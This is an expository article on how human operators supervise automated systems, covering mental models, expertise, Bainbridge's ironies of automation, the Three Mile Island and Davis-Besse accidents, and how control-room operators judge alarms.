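# Operator experience and mental models in the high-stakes supervision of autonomous systems

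## What supervising a machine demands, and what experience and mental models are

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Control-room staff in power stations, airline pilots using autopilot, and programmers who hand a job to an AI agent and check the result all work this way. The person is called the operator, whatever their job title, and an intervention is any act by which the operator stops, corrects, redirects or takes over from the machine. An operator clearly seems to need plenty of experience when a missed fault can kill people, but it is less obvious what that experience contributes, because most of it consists of hours in which the machine worked properly.

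### Between manual control and full autonomy

Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit the concept of supervisory control to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a co-author, Verplank, who proposed it in 1978 along with a scale of ten levels of automation. Supervisory control lies between the two ends of the scale, where either a person does everything by hand or the machine does everything. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to a comparison with an office, where a boss gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also closes the control loop, meaning that it senses the state of the process, acts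 on it and senses the result without waiting for the person. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing door.

The job can involve much more, as in a chemical plant where a controller heats and cools a vessel so that the mixture inside follows a set temperature curve for six hours. The operator first plans the run by choosing the recipe and deciding how much to leave to the controller and what would make her shut it down. Then she teaches the controller by entering the curve and its limits. While the batch runs, she monitors temperatures and valve positions and occasionally adjusts a target. If the cooling fails, she intervenes by working the valve herself or stopping the batch. Afterwards she learns from the run. If the cooling was too weak in hot weather, for example, she will put less in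 the vessel next time.

Sheridan's five supervisory functions are planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. They recur on different timescales. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a while, and lessons reach the next plan only at long intervals. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) counts six functions because he treats discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate one. Six seems the better count for judging operators, because an operator can watch a screen all night and miss a fault, or spot it at once and not know what to do.

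Operators can also intervene too little or too much, and Sheridan and Hennessy list reasons for each. An operator may hold back because the system has always done well, because she cannot cope, or because she forgets. She may meddle because the system once failed, because she does not understand what it would do if left alone, or because she likes to be involved.

One argument for keeping a human supervisor is that people handle nonroutine circumstances far better than any computer-based optimal controller. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) reported this as a general belief, but computers have changed a good deal since then. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave two reasons that do not depend on this belief: automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

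### Mental models, and what they are not

To judge whether the controller is handling the situation, the operator needs a mental model of the vessel. Her mental model is what she believes about how the system works, and she uses it to explain what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, arrived at much the same definition by asking what people use such models for. They found that the purposes common to engineering and psychology were describing what a system is for and what it looks like, explaining how it works and what state it is in, and predicting its future states. They defined the term by purpose because "mental model" was becoming another word for knowledge, and research on it risked concluding that people have to know something to do their jobs. They admitted that their definition did not entirely solve this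 problem.

The definition does not require a mental model to be right. For *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman watched people think aloud as they did arithmetic on pocket calculators. All were reasonably experienced with the machines, yet they pressed the clear key several times over, whether or not the calculator needed it. Most had used several makes and mixed up their features, and always clearing spared them from having to remember how each one worked. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that they have little ability to "run" their models in their heads. His observations were informal, and an extra keystroke on a calculator does no harm. The confusion between makes is more worrying for supervision because it is a case of bad transfer, in which experience with one machine worsens performance on another.

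Norman also proposed a notation in which t is the system, C(t) is the accurate account of it that designers and teachers work out, and M(t) is the user's own model of it. A researcher never sees M(t) and has only a reconstruction of it, C(M(t)). Even the designers' account can fail, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, because parts of a system may interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Asking operators what they believe is an uncertain method too, since many cannot put it into words and some act in ways that contradict what they say. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest instead asking operators to predict how likely each possible response to a given action is. An operator whose confident predictions keep failing needs better training or better information.

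Sheridan measured an operator's knowledge by how much it reduces her uncertainty. Suppose the vessel can be in one of four states: cooling healthy, cooling pipe clogging, valve sticking or thermometer drifting. An operator with no idea treats them as equally likely, so her uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An operator who feels certain of one state has no uncertainty left, so she scores 2 bits of knowledge, even if she is wrong. Sheridan therefore added a separate measure, calibration, which compares her expectations p with the true probabilities q. One version is the sum of q × log(q/p) over all the states, where zero means a perfect match. If the pipe is clogging and she had given that a 10% chance, the score in bits is log₂ 10, about 3.3. If she had ruled clogging out, p is zero and the score is infinite. Sheridan thought this made sense, because no amount of evidence will move a Bayesian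 reasoner who starts from zero. Real operators are not strict Bayesians, and some do change their minds. But the measure still shows that experience is dangerous when it has persuaded an operator that a certain fault does not happen.

A mental model lasts for years and helps produce situation awareness, which lasts only as long as the situation. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) gives Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving the elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status in the near future. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) illustrates how a mental model produces this awareness. A driver who sees 40 mph on the speedometer just after passing a 25 mph sign, and who knows that speeding can bring a ticket, concludes that she is in danger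 of getting one now. She still knows the rule after she brakes and that conclusion no longer applies.

The chemical vessel is a harder case, with the temperature exactly on target but the cooling valve crept open to 90%. An operator who knows that the controller compensates for a clogging pipe by opening the valve further will see that the cooling is failing, and that the controller will lose control of the temperature once the valve can open no more. An operator whose mental model lacks this sees only that the temperature is on target. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault by counteracting it so well that no trend shows until it is too late. The model also guides the operator's attention by suggesting which reading to check next and, in a busy control room, which failure alarm to deal with first.

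Moses and Shamo hold that an operator's knowledge must be sound, meaning true, and adequate, meaning enough to recognise bad behaviour whenever it occurs. No operator can have complete knowledge of what a complex system might do. They add that a mental model which starts from sound training can pick up unproven and perhaps false beliefs through repeated use. More time operating the system may therefore make the model worse.

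People often mistake a memorised procedure for a mental model, since both can lead to the right action. An operator who has learned a procedure for opening a bypass valve when the temperature alarm sounds will do well in the fault its author had in mind, but may do badly in any other. Sheridan and Hennessy doubt that training can ever spell out the right action for all circumstances, even for operators with considerable experience. Bainbridge found it ironic that plants train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that training, procedures and automation mostly treat human variability as a liability, even though few of them would work without it.

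Trust, as distinct from a mental model, is how far an operator is willing to rely on the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that she acts on how trustworthy she perceives the machine to be, whether or not it deserves that trust. A good model can justify low trust, as when she knows exactly how the thermometer drifts, and an operator can also trust a machine highly with hardly any model of it. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which relative novices sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm despite ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

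### Two accounts of how experience could help

Experience is time spent on a task, or the number of cases handled. Expertise is reliably better performance on a defined task, and demonstrating it requires measurement. Experienced people often lack expertise. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), discuss a 1992 review in which James Shanteau found real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. In a control room, it would mean that an operator who is excellent at start-ups may be ordinary at diagnosing a failed pump.

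Researchers also measure expertise by different standards. Those who study experts at work usually ask colleagues who the best people are. More sceptical researchers compare professionals with a statistical formula given the same information. This is a much harder test, and even the best operator in a plant can do worse than the formula.

Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø laboratory, offered one account of what changes with experience. As Sheridan and Hennessy summarise it, he divided behaviour into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like steering. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar condition triggers a familiar sequence of actions. Knowledge-based behaviour is slow, because the person has to assess the circumstances against the goals and weigh alternative strategies. On this account, practice turns reasoning into rules and rules into automatic responses, which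 frees attention for anything unusual. Bainbridge reports studies of plant operators that are consistent with this. Experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with the minimum number of actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target.

Operators don't move permanently from one level to the next, though. Bainbridge points out that the choice between reflex and reasoning also depends on how uncertain the situation is, so the same operator may handle the same element of a task differently on different days. Even a veteran has to return to slow reasoning when a new kind of fault appears. Old habits can then get in the way, and Sheridan and Hennessy list interference from highly trained or familiar patterns among operator mistakes.

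Gary Klein's account came from fieldwork with fire commanders, who have to decide too fast to list their options. The commanders usually thought of a single course of action, although Klein and two colleagues had expected in 1986 to find them comparing two. They drew on patterns from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, then rehearsed the action in their heads to see if it would work. If it had a flaw they changed it, and if they could not easily change it they moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls these recognition-primed decisions. Experience lets commanders recognise a situation as a familiar type, and it gives them the mental model that makes the rehearsal realistic.

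Kahneman and Klein also describe research on neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. By asking about particular incidents, interviewers identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers validated the cues with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme on them. This is better evidence than most because others could check and teach the nurses' skill.

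*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, reports that researchers no longer argue over whether expert judgment exists and accept that it emerges only under specifiable conditions. Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting bad intuitions, and Klein, who had spent his documenting good ones, expected to disagree, but together they name two such conditions. The environment must offer regular cues, so that what a person can observe has a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Confidence is not evidence that an intuition is sound, because people feel just as sure of unfounded ones.

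Machines often meet the demand for regular cues. A clogging pipe, for example, affects valve position in much the same way each time. Useful feedback is harder to get. Suppose the vessel's controller fails once in 2,000 batches and an operator supervises 400 batches a year. She will meet one failure every five years on average, and if there are four equally common kinds of failure, she will meet each kind once in twenty years. A fire commander sees fires far more often. Between failures, she leaves the controller alone and promptly sees the batch come out fine, but it would have done so whether or not she was paying attention. When she steps in early and no failure follows, she often cannot tell whether she prevented one.

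Researchers face the same scarcity. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a study of nuclear plant failures in which analysts had only four major events to work on and needed nearly 120 hours to reconstruct the decisions in each.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the problem in a five-page paper that is still the natural starting point. She begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to replace them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often with little support in doing them. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

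Taking over requires skill with the controls, and that skill fades without use, which is now called skill decay. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be inexperienced. If she controls the valve by hand, she may set the temperature swinging and then struggle to tell whether the fault or her own clumsiness is causing the swings. She takes over when something is already wrong with the process, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

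Knowledge also fades without use, since people most easily retrieve what they use often. Bainbridge gives the example of any school subject in which the reader once passed an examination. This kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked, so classroom theory is a poor substitute. Bainbridge also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

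An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time, so she acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a human operator. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms can do the watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And where a computer has the job because it decides faster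 and on more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so Bainbridge concluded that these systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's findings and some knowledge of industrial plants, and she didn't test it with an experiment of her own. Some of the studies she cites point the other way. In one by Ephrath and Young, people did better with manual control of a single loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies, presumably because their minds were free. So automation can also give operators time to think in a crisis, provided they know enough about the system to use that time.

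The most direct evidence on practice comes from a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens, which Rouse and Morris describe. One group trained by controlling a system by hand and another by monitoring it under automatic control. When both groups then had to monitor, the people who had trained by hand were clearly better at it, even though they no longer had the feel of the control stick to guide them. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models and were using different information. Rouse and Morris accept that the training made a difference but warn that such results give only indirect insight into what the models are like. An operator's years of service would not show this difference in training, because they combine hours of manual control with hours of monitoring. An employer would also need to know what the operator has experience of, how they gained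 it, and which parts of supervision it helps with.

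## Three Mile Island, 1979: trained operators with the wrong picture of the reactor

Four licensed operators were running Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania when it broke down on March 28, 1979. They had years of reactor experience between them, but they cut back the pumps that would have saved the core, and it partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, ranks this in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

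### The first two hours

A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny reconstructed the first minutes of the accident almost second by second. The reactor had two separate loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the core to the secondary loop, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. Just after 4 a.m., while workers were trying to clear a blocked pipe, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. The primary loop heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed.

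When the pressure dropped again, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The valve's lamp in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical command to open. When the command ended, the lamp went out, and the operators believed the valve was shut. Water from the reactor escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which force cold water into the primary loop. The water level in a tank called the pressuriser then rose until the tank was full. According to an NRC investigator in *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979), the operators responded by throttling the emergency flow to a minimum and draining water from the loop as fast as they could. The Kemeny Commission reported that they cut the flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute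 to under 100.

### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

The pressuriser is a tall tank joined to the primary loop by a pipe at its base. Heaters keep the water in it at boiling point, so a cushion of steam sits on top and holds the loop under pressure. There should be no steam anywhere else in the loop. As long as that is true, the level in the tank shows how much water the loop contains. Operators relied on this level because they had no gauge for the water level over the core.

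The level becomes misleading once the rest of the loop starts to boil. At the normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), water boils at about 645°F, which is hotter than the water in the loop. At 900 psi, it boils at about 530°F. A fall in pressure can therefore make the water boil without any extra heat. At 900 psi, steam takes up more than twenty times as much room as the water it came from.

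Suppose a loop holds 100 barrels of water, 10 barrels escape through the valve, and one of the remaining 90 boils into about 23 barrels of steam. The contents now need 89 + 23 = 112 barrels of space. The pipes cannot stretch, so the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, where the cushion is already escaping through the open valve. The water level there rises even though a tenth of the water has gone.

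The operators therefore had two readings that seemed to contradict each other. They trusted the high level reading, which suggested too much water, over the low pressure reading, which suggested too little.

### The rule against "going solid"

Operators call a pressuriser with no steam cushion "solid". Liquid water barely compresses, so pumps that push more of it into a solid system can drive the pressure up very quickly and perhaps break something. The plant's written procedure prohibited operators from filling the pressuriser to this point except for a pressure test, and no emergency procedure made an exception.

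Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who came in later that morning, explained the danger of "going solid" in the *Deposition of Metropolitan Edison Company by Brian A. Mehler* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). He said the pumps could take the system up to 3,125 psi, the most they could deliver. When the lawyer pressed him, he agreed that the safety valves would open at 2,500 psi and that the system would almost certainly never reach 3,125. He had never really looked at it that way before. To him the rule had always been "Don't go solid", though he couldn't remember an instructor saying it outright because it was "always implied". Mehler knew the reason for the rule but had never used it to work out when the rule might not apply.

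A common explanation is that this fear came from the US Navy. All four men on shift (the supervisor William Zewe, the foreman Frederick Scheimann, and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust) had been in the Navy's nuclear programme. A submarine's reactor is small and gives off far less heat after it shuts down, so its crew has less reason to fear losing water and relatively more reason to fear overfilling. If the four men ranked the dangers the same way at a large power station, they misapplied their Navy experience.

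Naval service can't be the whole explanation, because Mehler evidently learned the same rule from civilian training. He had repaired ground equipment in the Air Force, made awnings and storm doors, and worked in the coal gang and boiler room of a coal-fired power station. He learned about reactors at Three Mile Island, starting with a 48-week course in 1969.

Once the operators believed that the loop was too full, they could find another reason for most of what they saw. Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the rapidly rising level had convinced him that the emergency pumps were delivering too much water. Zewe concluded from a radiation alarm that a tube had burst in one of the steam generators, and he isolated that generator. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, but the operators were used to it being warm because the valves on top of the pressuriser had been leaking slightly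 before the accident. When the main coolant pumps began to shake from pumping steam along with the water, the operators switched them off to protect them, which stopped most of the remaining flow through the core.

They did all this during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. The Kemeny Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to suppress the unimportant ones so that the crew could concentrate on the rest. The alarms lit up on panels around the room, while a computer printed a record of them line by line. The printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. Faust said afterwards that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

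### Who found the open valve

Mehler got a call at home at about 5 a.m., as it was normal practice to call in a second supervisor after a shutdown, and he reached the control room at about 5:45. He saw that the pressure was steady at roughly 900 psi and the pressuriser was completely full, which he took to mean that there was steam in the pipes leading out of the reactor. He had never seen this happen or been trained for it, but he knew that another shift had once got steam in the same pipes, he thought while heating the plant up.

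Mehler reasoned that the pressure wasn't recovering because either a valve was open or the pressuriser's heaters weren't working. The heaters had a history of tripping their breakers, so a colleague went to check and found all the breakers closed. Meanwhile, Mehler called up the temperatures downstream of the valves on the computer. The pipe from the relief valve was about 26 degrees hotter than the pipes from the two safety valves, although the lamp still indicated that the relief valve was closed. Mehler told Scheimann to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line, and the pressure began to rise.

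He recalled that this took about fifteen minutes, but according to the plant's records the block valve was closed at about 6:20, which makes it closer to thirty-five minutes. He may not deserve all the credit, because at around the same time a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked on a conference call whether the valve was shut.

It helped Mehler that he had no theory to defend, but he also had an easier problem than the crew. They had watched the level and pressure move in opposite directions while alarms went off around them, whereas he arrived after the readings had settled. The crew also told him that they had already checked the pipe temperatures and seen no difference. Mehler later guessed that hot steam had spread through a shared discharge line and warmed all the sensors alike, though he told the NRC that this was only a guess. If he was right, he may have succeeded simply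 because he looked at a better time.

His diagnosis was incomplete too. Coming to the problem fresh, he found the leak but did not see that the core was short of water. He thought the valve was "weeping", meaning leaking a little, when it had been wide open since the start, and he didn't check how much water the emergency pumps were delivering. He next planned to go into the reactor building with a colleague and vent the steam by hand, but the radiation alarms came on at about 6:45 and made that impossible.

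The crew could have closed the block valve at any time that morning with almost no downside. The NRC's interviewer told Mehler he was a little surprised that they hadn't done it sooner. But Mehler testified that he had never been trained to suspect, each time the relief valve opened, that it might have stuck open.

### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

The same thing had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On September 24, 1977, the reactor lost the water supply to its steam generators, and its relief valve stuck open. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the first twenty minutes were almost identical to those at Three Mile Island, including the decision to turn off the emergency pumps when the pressuriser level rose. Five licensed operators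 took part in that decision or went along with it.

Then Derivan realised what was happening, and the crew stopped the leak before it did any harm. They also had more time, because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and had much less heat to remove. The trained rule still held them back, though. Derivan adds that they were reluctant to turn the pumps back on even after they understood why the level was so high.

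Babcock & Wilcox had several chances to pass on the lesson. On November 1, 1977, an engineer named Kelly wrote in a memo that the operators had stopped the pumps without regard to the pressure, and he suggested new guidelines. Nine days later, a colleague named Walters replied that the operators had acted correctly given their training. Like the company's training department, he assumed that pressure and pressuriser level would fall together in a leak. In February 1978 another engineer, Bert Dunn, warned that the same event at full power could damage the core. No new instructions reached the plants in time. Mehler told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that he had not heard of Davis-Besse before March 28.

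Derivan thinks Kelly's memo failed partly because it never mentioned the strangest fact, that the level had risen as the water boiled. Walters could therefore treat the memo as a complaint about operators. In Derivan's view, the manufacturer had taught a sound response to leaks low in the system, where the level does fall, but had never properly analysed a leak from the steam at the top of the pressuriser. The manufacturer was also strict about not filling the system, and trainees who let the emergency pumps fill it failed their certification exam.

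### Was it the operators' understanding or the control room?

A rival explanation, which has much in its favour, is that bad displays and withheld information caused the accident. The lamp was misleading, the panel for the sumps where escaped water collects was behind the main console, and no instrument showed that the combination of temperature and pressure meant boiling. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operators absorbed the blame for a system they only partly controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. She points out that even the Kemeny report, which criticised the organisations involved, concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

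Elish is less reliable on the details. She writes, for example, that nothing in the control room indicated the closed valves that blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes. But the Kemeny Commission described two lights that did, one of them hidden by a maintenance tag. Her argument about blame doesn't depend on this detail.

The two explanations are compatible, because the meltdown required both the misleading lamp and the operators' mistaken belief about the pressuriser. If the lamp had shown the valve's real position, the operators would probably have closed the block valve within minutes, and their mistaken belief would have done little harm. If they had known that the pressuriser's water level can rise while water is escaping, they would have left the emergency pumps on even with the misleading lamp. Derivan agrees with the general view that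 the accident would then have been minor.

Davis-Besse is the best evidence that the operators' mental model mattered in its own right. Crews at the two plants made the same wrong decision, and the crew that had worked out what was happening still hesitated to reverse it. A better lamp would not have prevented that. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, also blames both equipment failure and the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition.

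The operators got their model of the reactor from their training, so none of this puts them at fault. Derivan suspects that the official investigators knew the manufacturer's training was the root cause and chose not to say so, partly because a lawsuit was coming. He calls this speculation, and he has a personal stake because he had made the same decision as the operators. The plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox settled the suit in 1983 without a finding on liability.

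### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, an operator in an emergency had to decide what had gone wrong and then follow the procedure for that event. An operator who wrongly diagnosed a burst tube could follow the burst-tube procedure perfectly and make things worse. After Three Mile Island, American plants moved to symptom-based procedures, which let operators respond to the state of the reactor before they know the cause.

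One of the main symptoms is the subcooling margin, or how far the water is from boiling:

margin = boiling point at the current pressure − actual water temperature

Water at 530°F is about 115 degrees below boiling at normal reactor pressure, but at 900 psi it has no margin. When the margin disappears, the operator must run the emergency pumps at full flow and keep them on regardless of the pressuriser level. The NRC also required plants to install meters for this margin and instruments that show the relief valve's actual position. By June 1979, the rule at Three Mile Island's other reactor against letting the pressuriser fill completely with water included a new phrase, "Except as required by emergency procedures".

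The old rule was also based on a symptom, but a high pressuriser level can mean too much water or too little, whereas a lost subcooling margin means that the water is boiling or about to boil. Symptom-based procedures spare operators from having to diagnose the fault in an emergency, but engineers must still work out in advance what each symptom can mean. Babcock & Wilcox had not done that for a leak at the top of the pressuriser.

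Simulators have the same limitation. Three Mile Island's operators had trained on one that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, shared among its customers. According to the Kemeny Commission, before the accident this simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. A 1987 NRC rule pushed plants towards simulators that copy their own control rooms. These let operators practise with the right switches and gauges, but they also have to model the plant's physics correctly.

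## Control rooms: how operators decide which alarms matter

The crew at Three Mile Island faced more than 100 alarms within minutes, but alarms also go off on ordinary shifts when nothing much is wrong. Some are false alarms, with no fault behind them. Others are nuisance alarms, which are correct but call for no action, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that the operator has just switched off. An operator who fully investigated every alarm would have no time for anything else, so she has to decide which ones to ignore.

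Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, describes how control desk engineers say they respond to alarms. They notice an alarm and accept it, which usually silences the horn. Then they quickly decide whether to ignore it, monitor it, try a simple fix or look for the cause. Even if they suspect something serious, they may try the simple fix first to see what happens.

In Stanton's example, an alarm indicates that a pump filling a tank has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the vessel feeding it may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have started the pump with the valve closed. Opening the valve helps only in the last case. Stopping the pump protects it in all four cases, but the tank doesn't get filled and the operator still doesn't know the cause.

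### Watching a plant that is running normally

In the 1990s, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns studied how operators in nuclear control rooms monitor a plant on a normal day, and they published their main results in 2000. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes the first two sites, both in Canada. The older control room had almost only hard-wired analogue instruments, and the newer one had slightly more computer technology. The researchers watched operators at work and interviewed them. At a third, more computerised plant, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw observed 11 operators for about 88 hours (*How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, 2001). They later reported a total of 38 operators and roughly 288 hours across all three plants.

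Roth concluded that monitoring a normally running plant was closer to problem solving than to vigilance. The control rooms were noisy, and the hard part was picking out the few changes that mattered from the many that didn't. Many people, including Bainbridge, had treated this monitoring as a vigilance task, in which very little happens.

A skilled operator knows what work is going on in the plant and which alarms it should set off. Stanton notes that an operator who knows a section is under maintenance will not be surprised by an abnormal reading from it. The work is a possible explanation for the alarm, and the operator can check it against other indications. For example, if switching pumps caused a low-flow alarm, the second pump should be running and the flow should soon recover. If the flow stays low, the operator needs another explanation.

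Operators also changed the control room to suit themselves, which Roth and her colleagues called "finishing the design". They removed or reduced meaningless changes on the displays, made important information stand out and created information that the designers had not planned. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) mention in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* that operators in the field studies tightened an alarm limit or created an extra early alarm when they suspected that a reading was drifting. An operator who suspects that a tank's inlet valve leaks could, for example, lower the tank's alarm limit from 90% full to 60%. She would then hear about the leak much sooner and could watch something else in the meantime.

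However, Herdt and colleagues report that letting operators change alarm limits sometimes leads to more missed events, and that resetting the alarms is extra work. If an operator forgets to move the tank's limit back, the alarm will also go off at a different point than the next shift expects.

Operators used many of the same strategies at the computerised plant, but carried them out differently. According to *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* (1998), which covers the same 88 hours, they needed to know more about the interface itself than operators in the older control rooms did. A wall of dials keeps everything in view and leaves the operator to add whatever is missing, whereas computer screens require her to choose a few displays out of many. Experience in an older control room may therefore prepare operators well for understanding the plant but less well for using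 the screens. Operators also kept their workload within what they could handle.

The researchers recorded what operators did, but not how many faults the operators caught or how beginners would have performed. Their studies are therefore good evidence of how experienced operators monitor a plant, but weak evidence that these habits improve fault detection.

### What makes an operator look

The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed a model of attention that helps explain what experience might contribute. It is called SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value, and in its simplest form it is a sum:

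tendency to look = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

Salience is how strongly something catches the eye, as a flashing lamp does. Effort is the work of reaching the information, such as turning around or opening another screen. Expectancy is the operator's estimate of how likely she is to find something new there, and value is how much that information matters. The weights s, f, x and v set how much each term counts. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built the model into NASA software that predicts where operators will direct their attention.

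In the chemical vessel example, the controller keeps the temperature on target by opening the cooling valve wider and wider. A lamp is flashing because of a routine pump switch, while the valve position is on another screen. Suppose all four weights are 1 and each term is scored from 0 to 3. For a beginner, the lamp might score 3 for salience and 1 each for effort, expectancy and value, which gives 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The valve position might get 0 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so she looks at the lamp. An experienced operator knows why the lamp is flashing, so its expectancy and value fall to 0 and its total to 2. She also knows that a wide-open valve can be a sign of a clogged pipe, so the valve position gets 0 − 2 + 3 + 3 = 4 and she looks there first.

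Experience mainly changes expectancy and value. It can also reduce effort a little, because an experienced operator knows which screen to open. Experience doesn't itself change salience, such as the brightness of a lamp, but operators can change salience by moving an alarm limit or rearranging a display.

Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, cite Wickens for the view that salient things rarely draw a skilled operator's attention unless they are also meaningful. In their experiment, 14 students monitored four ventilation fans in a simulated subway fire, and their attention closely matched a model based on importance and uncertainty. However, the researchers had told the students how important each fan was, whereas operators in a real control room must learn this from training or experience.

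Comparisons of novices and experts come mostly from aviation. When researchers showed 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots videos of a cockpit with malfunctioning instruments, the pilots detected more of the malfunctions. They looked at each instrument for less time, moved between instruments more often and directed more of their looks at relevant areas. Other studies have also found that expert pilots make shorter and more frequent checks. These findings fit the model, but comparing pilots with non-pilots mixes the effect of experience with that of basic training, so it doesn't show how much further years of experience help a trained pilot.

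Expectancy can also cause experienced operators to miss events, because they have little reason to look where nothing ever happens. Many aircraft accidents have happened partly because pilots missed an inconspicuous change outside the centre of their vision. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended SEEV to predict when people will miss something, and compared the extended model with 25 studies in which pilots missed safety-critical events they had not expected.

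### How likely is a real fault?

After noticing an alarm, an operator needs to judge how likely it is that something is wrong. Suppose an alarm sounds for 95% of faults and also in 5% of checks when there is no fault. Because faults are rare, the chance that there is a fault when the alarm sounds is lower than 95%, though it is easy to confuse the two figures.

If 1% of checks involve a fault, 10,000 checks will include 100 with a fault and 9,900 without one. The alarm will sound for 95 of the checks with a fault and 495 of those without. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real.

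An operator's knowledge of the situation can change this figure a great deal. She might put the prior chance of a fault at only 0.1% if she knows about a pump switch that explains the alarm, or at 20% if she has noticed that a related reading has drifted.

| What the operator knows | Chance of a fault before the alarm | Real alarms in 10,000 checks | Alarms without a fault | Chance of a fault after the alarm |
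|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| A pump switch explains the alarm | 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| A related reading has drifted | 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

The same alarm can therefore be almost meaningless or close to proof. The calculation is quicker with odds. The alarm is 95 / 5 = 19 times as likely to sound with a fault as without one, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, which is again a 16% probability.

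Switching pumps usually makes a harmless alarm more likely, rather than making a fault rarer as the pump switch example assumed for simplicity. If the alarm sounds in half of all fault-free pump switches, it is only 95 / 50 = 1.9 times as likely with a fault as without one. Starting from the original 1%, the chance of a fault is then about 2%. This matches the earlier result, but the calculation now uses what the operator needs to know, which is how often this kind of work sets off this alarm when there is no fault.

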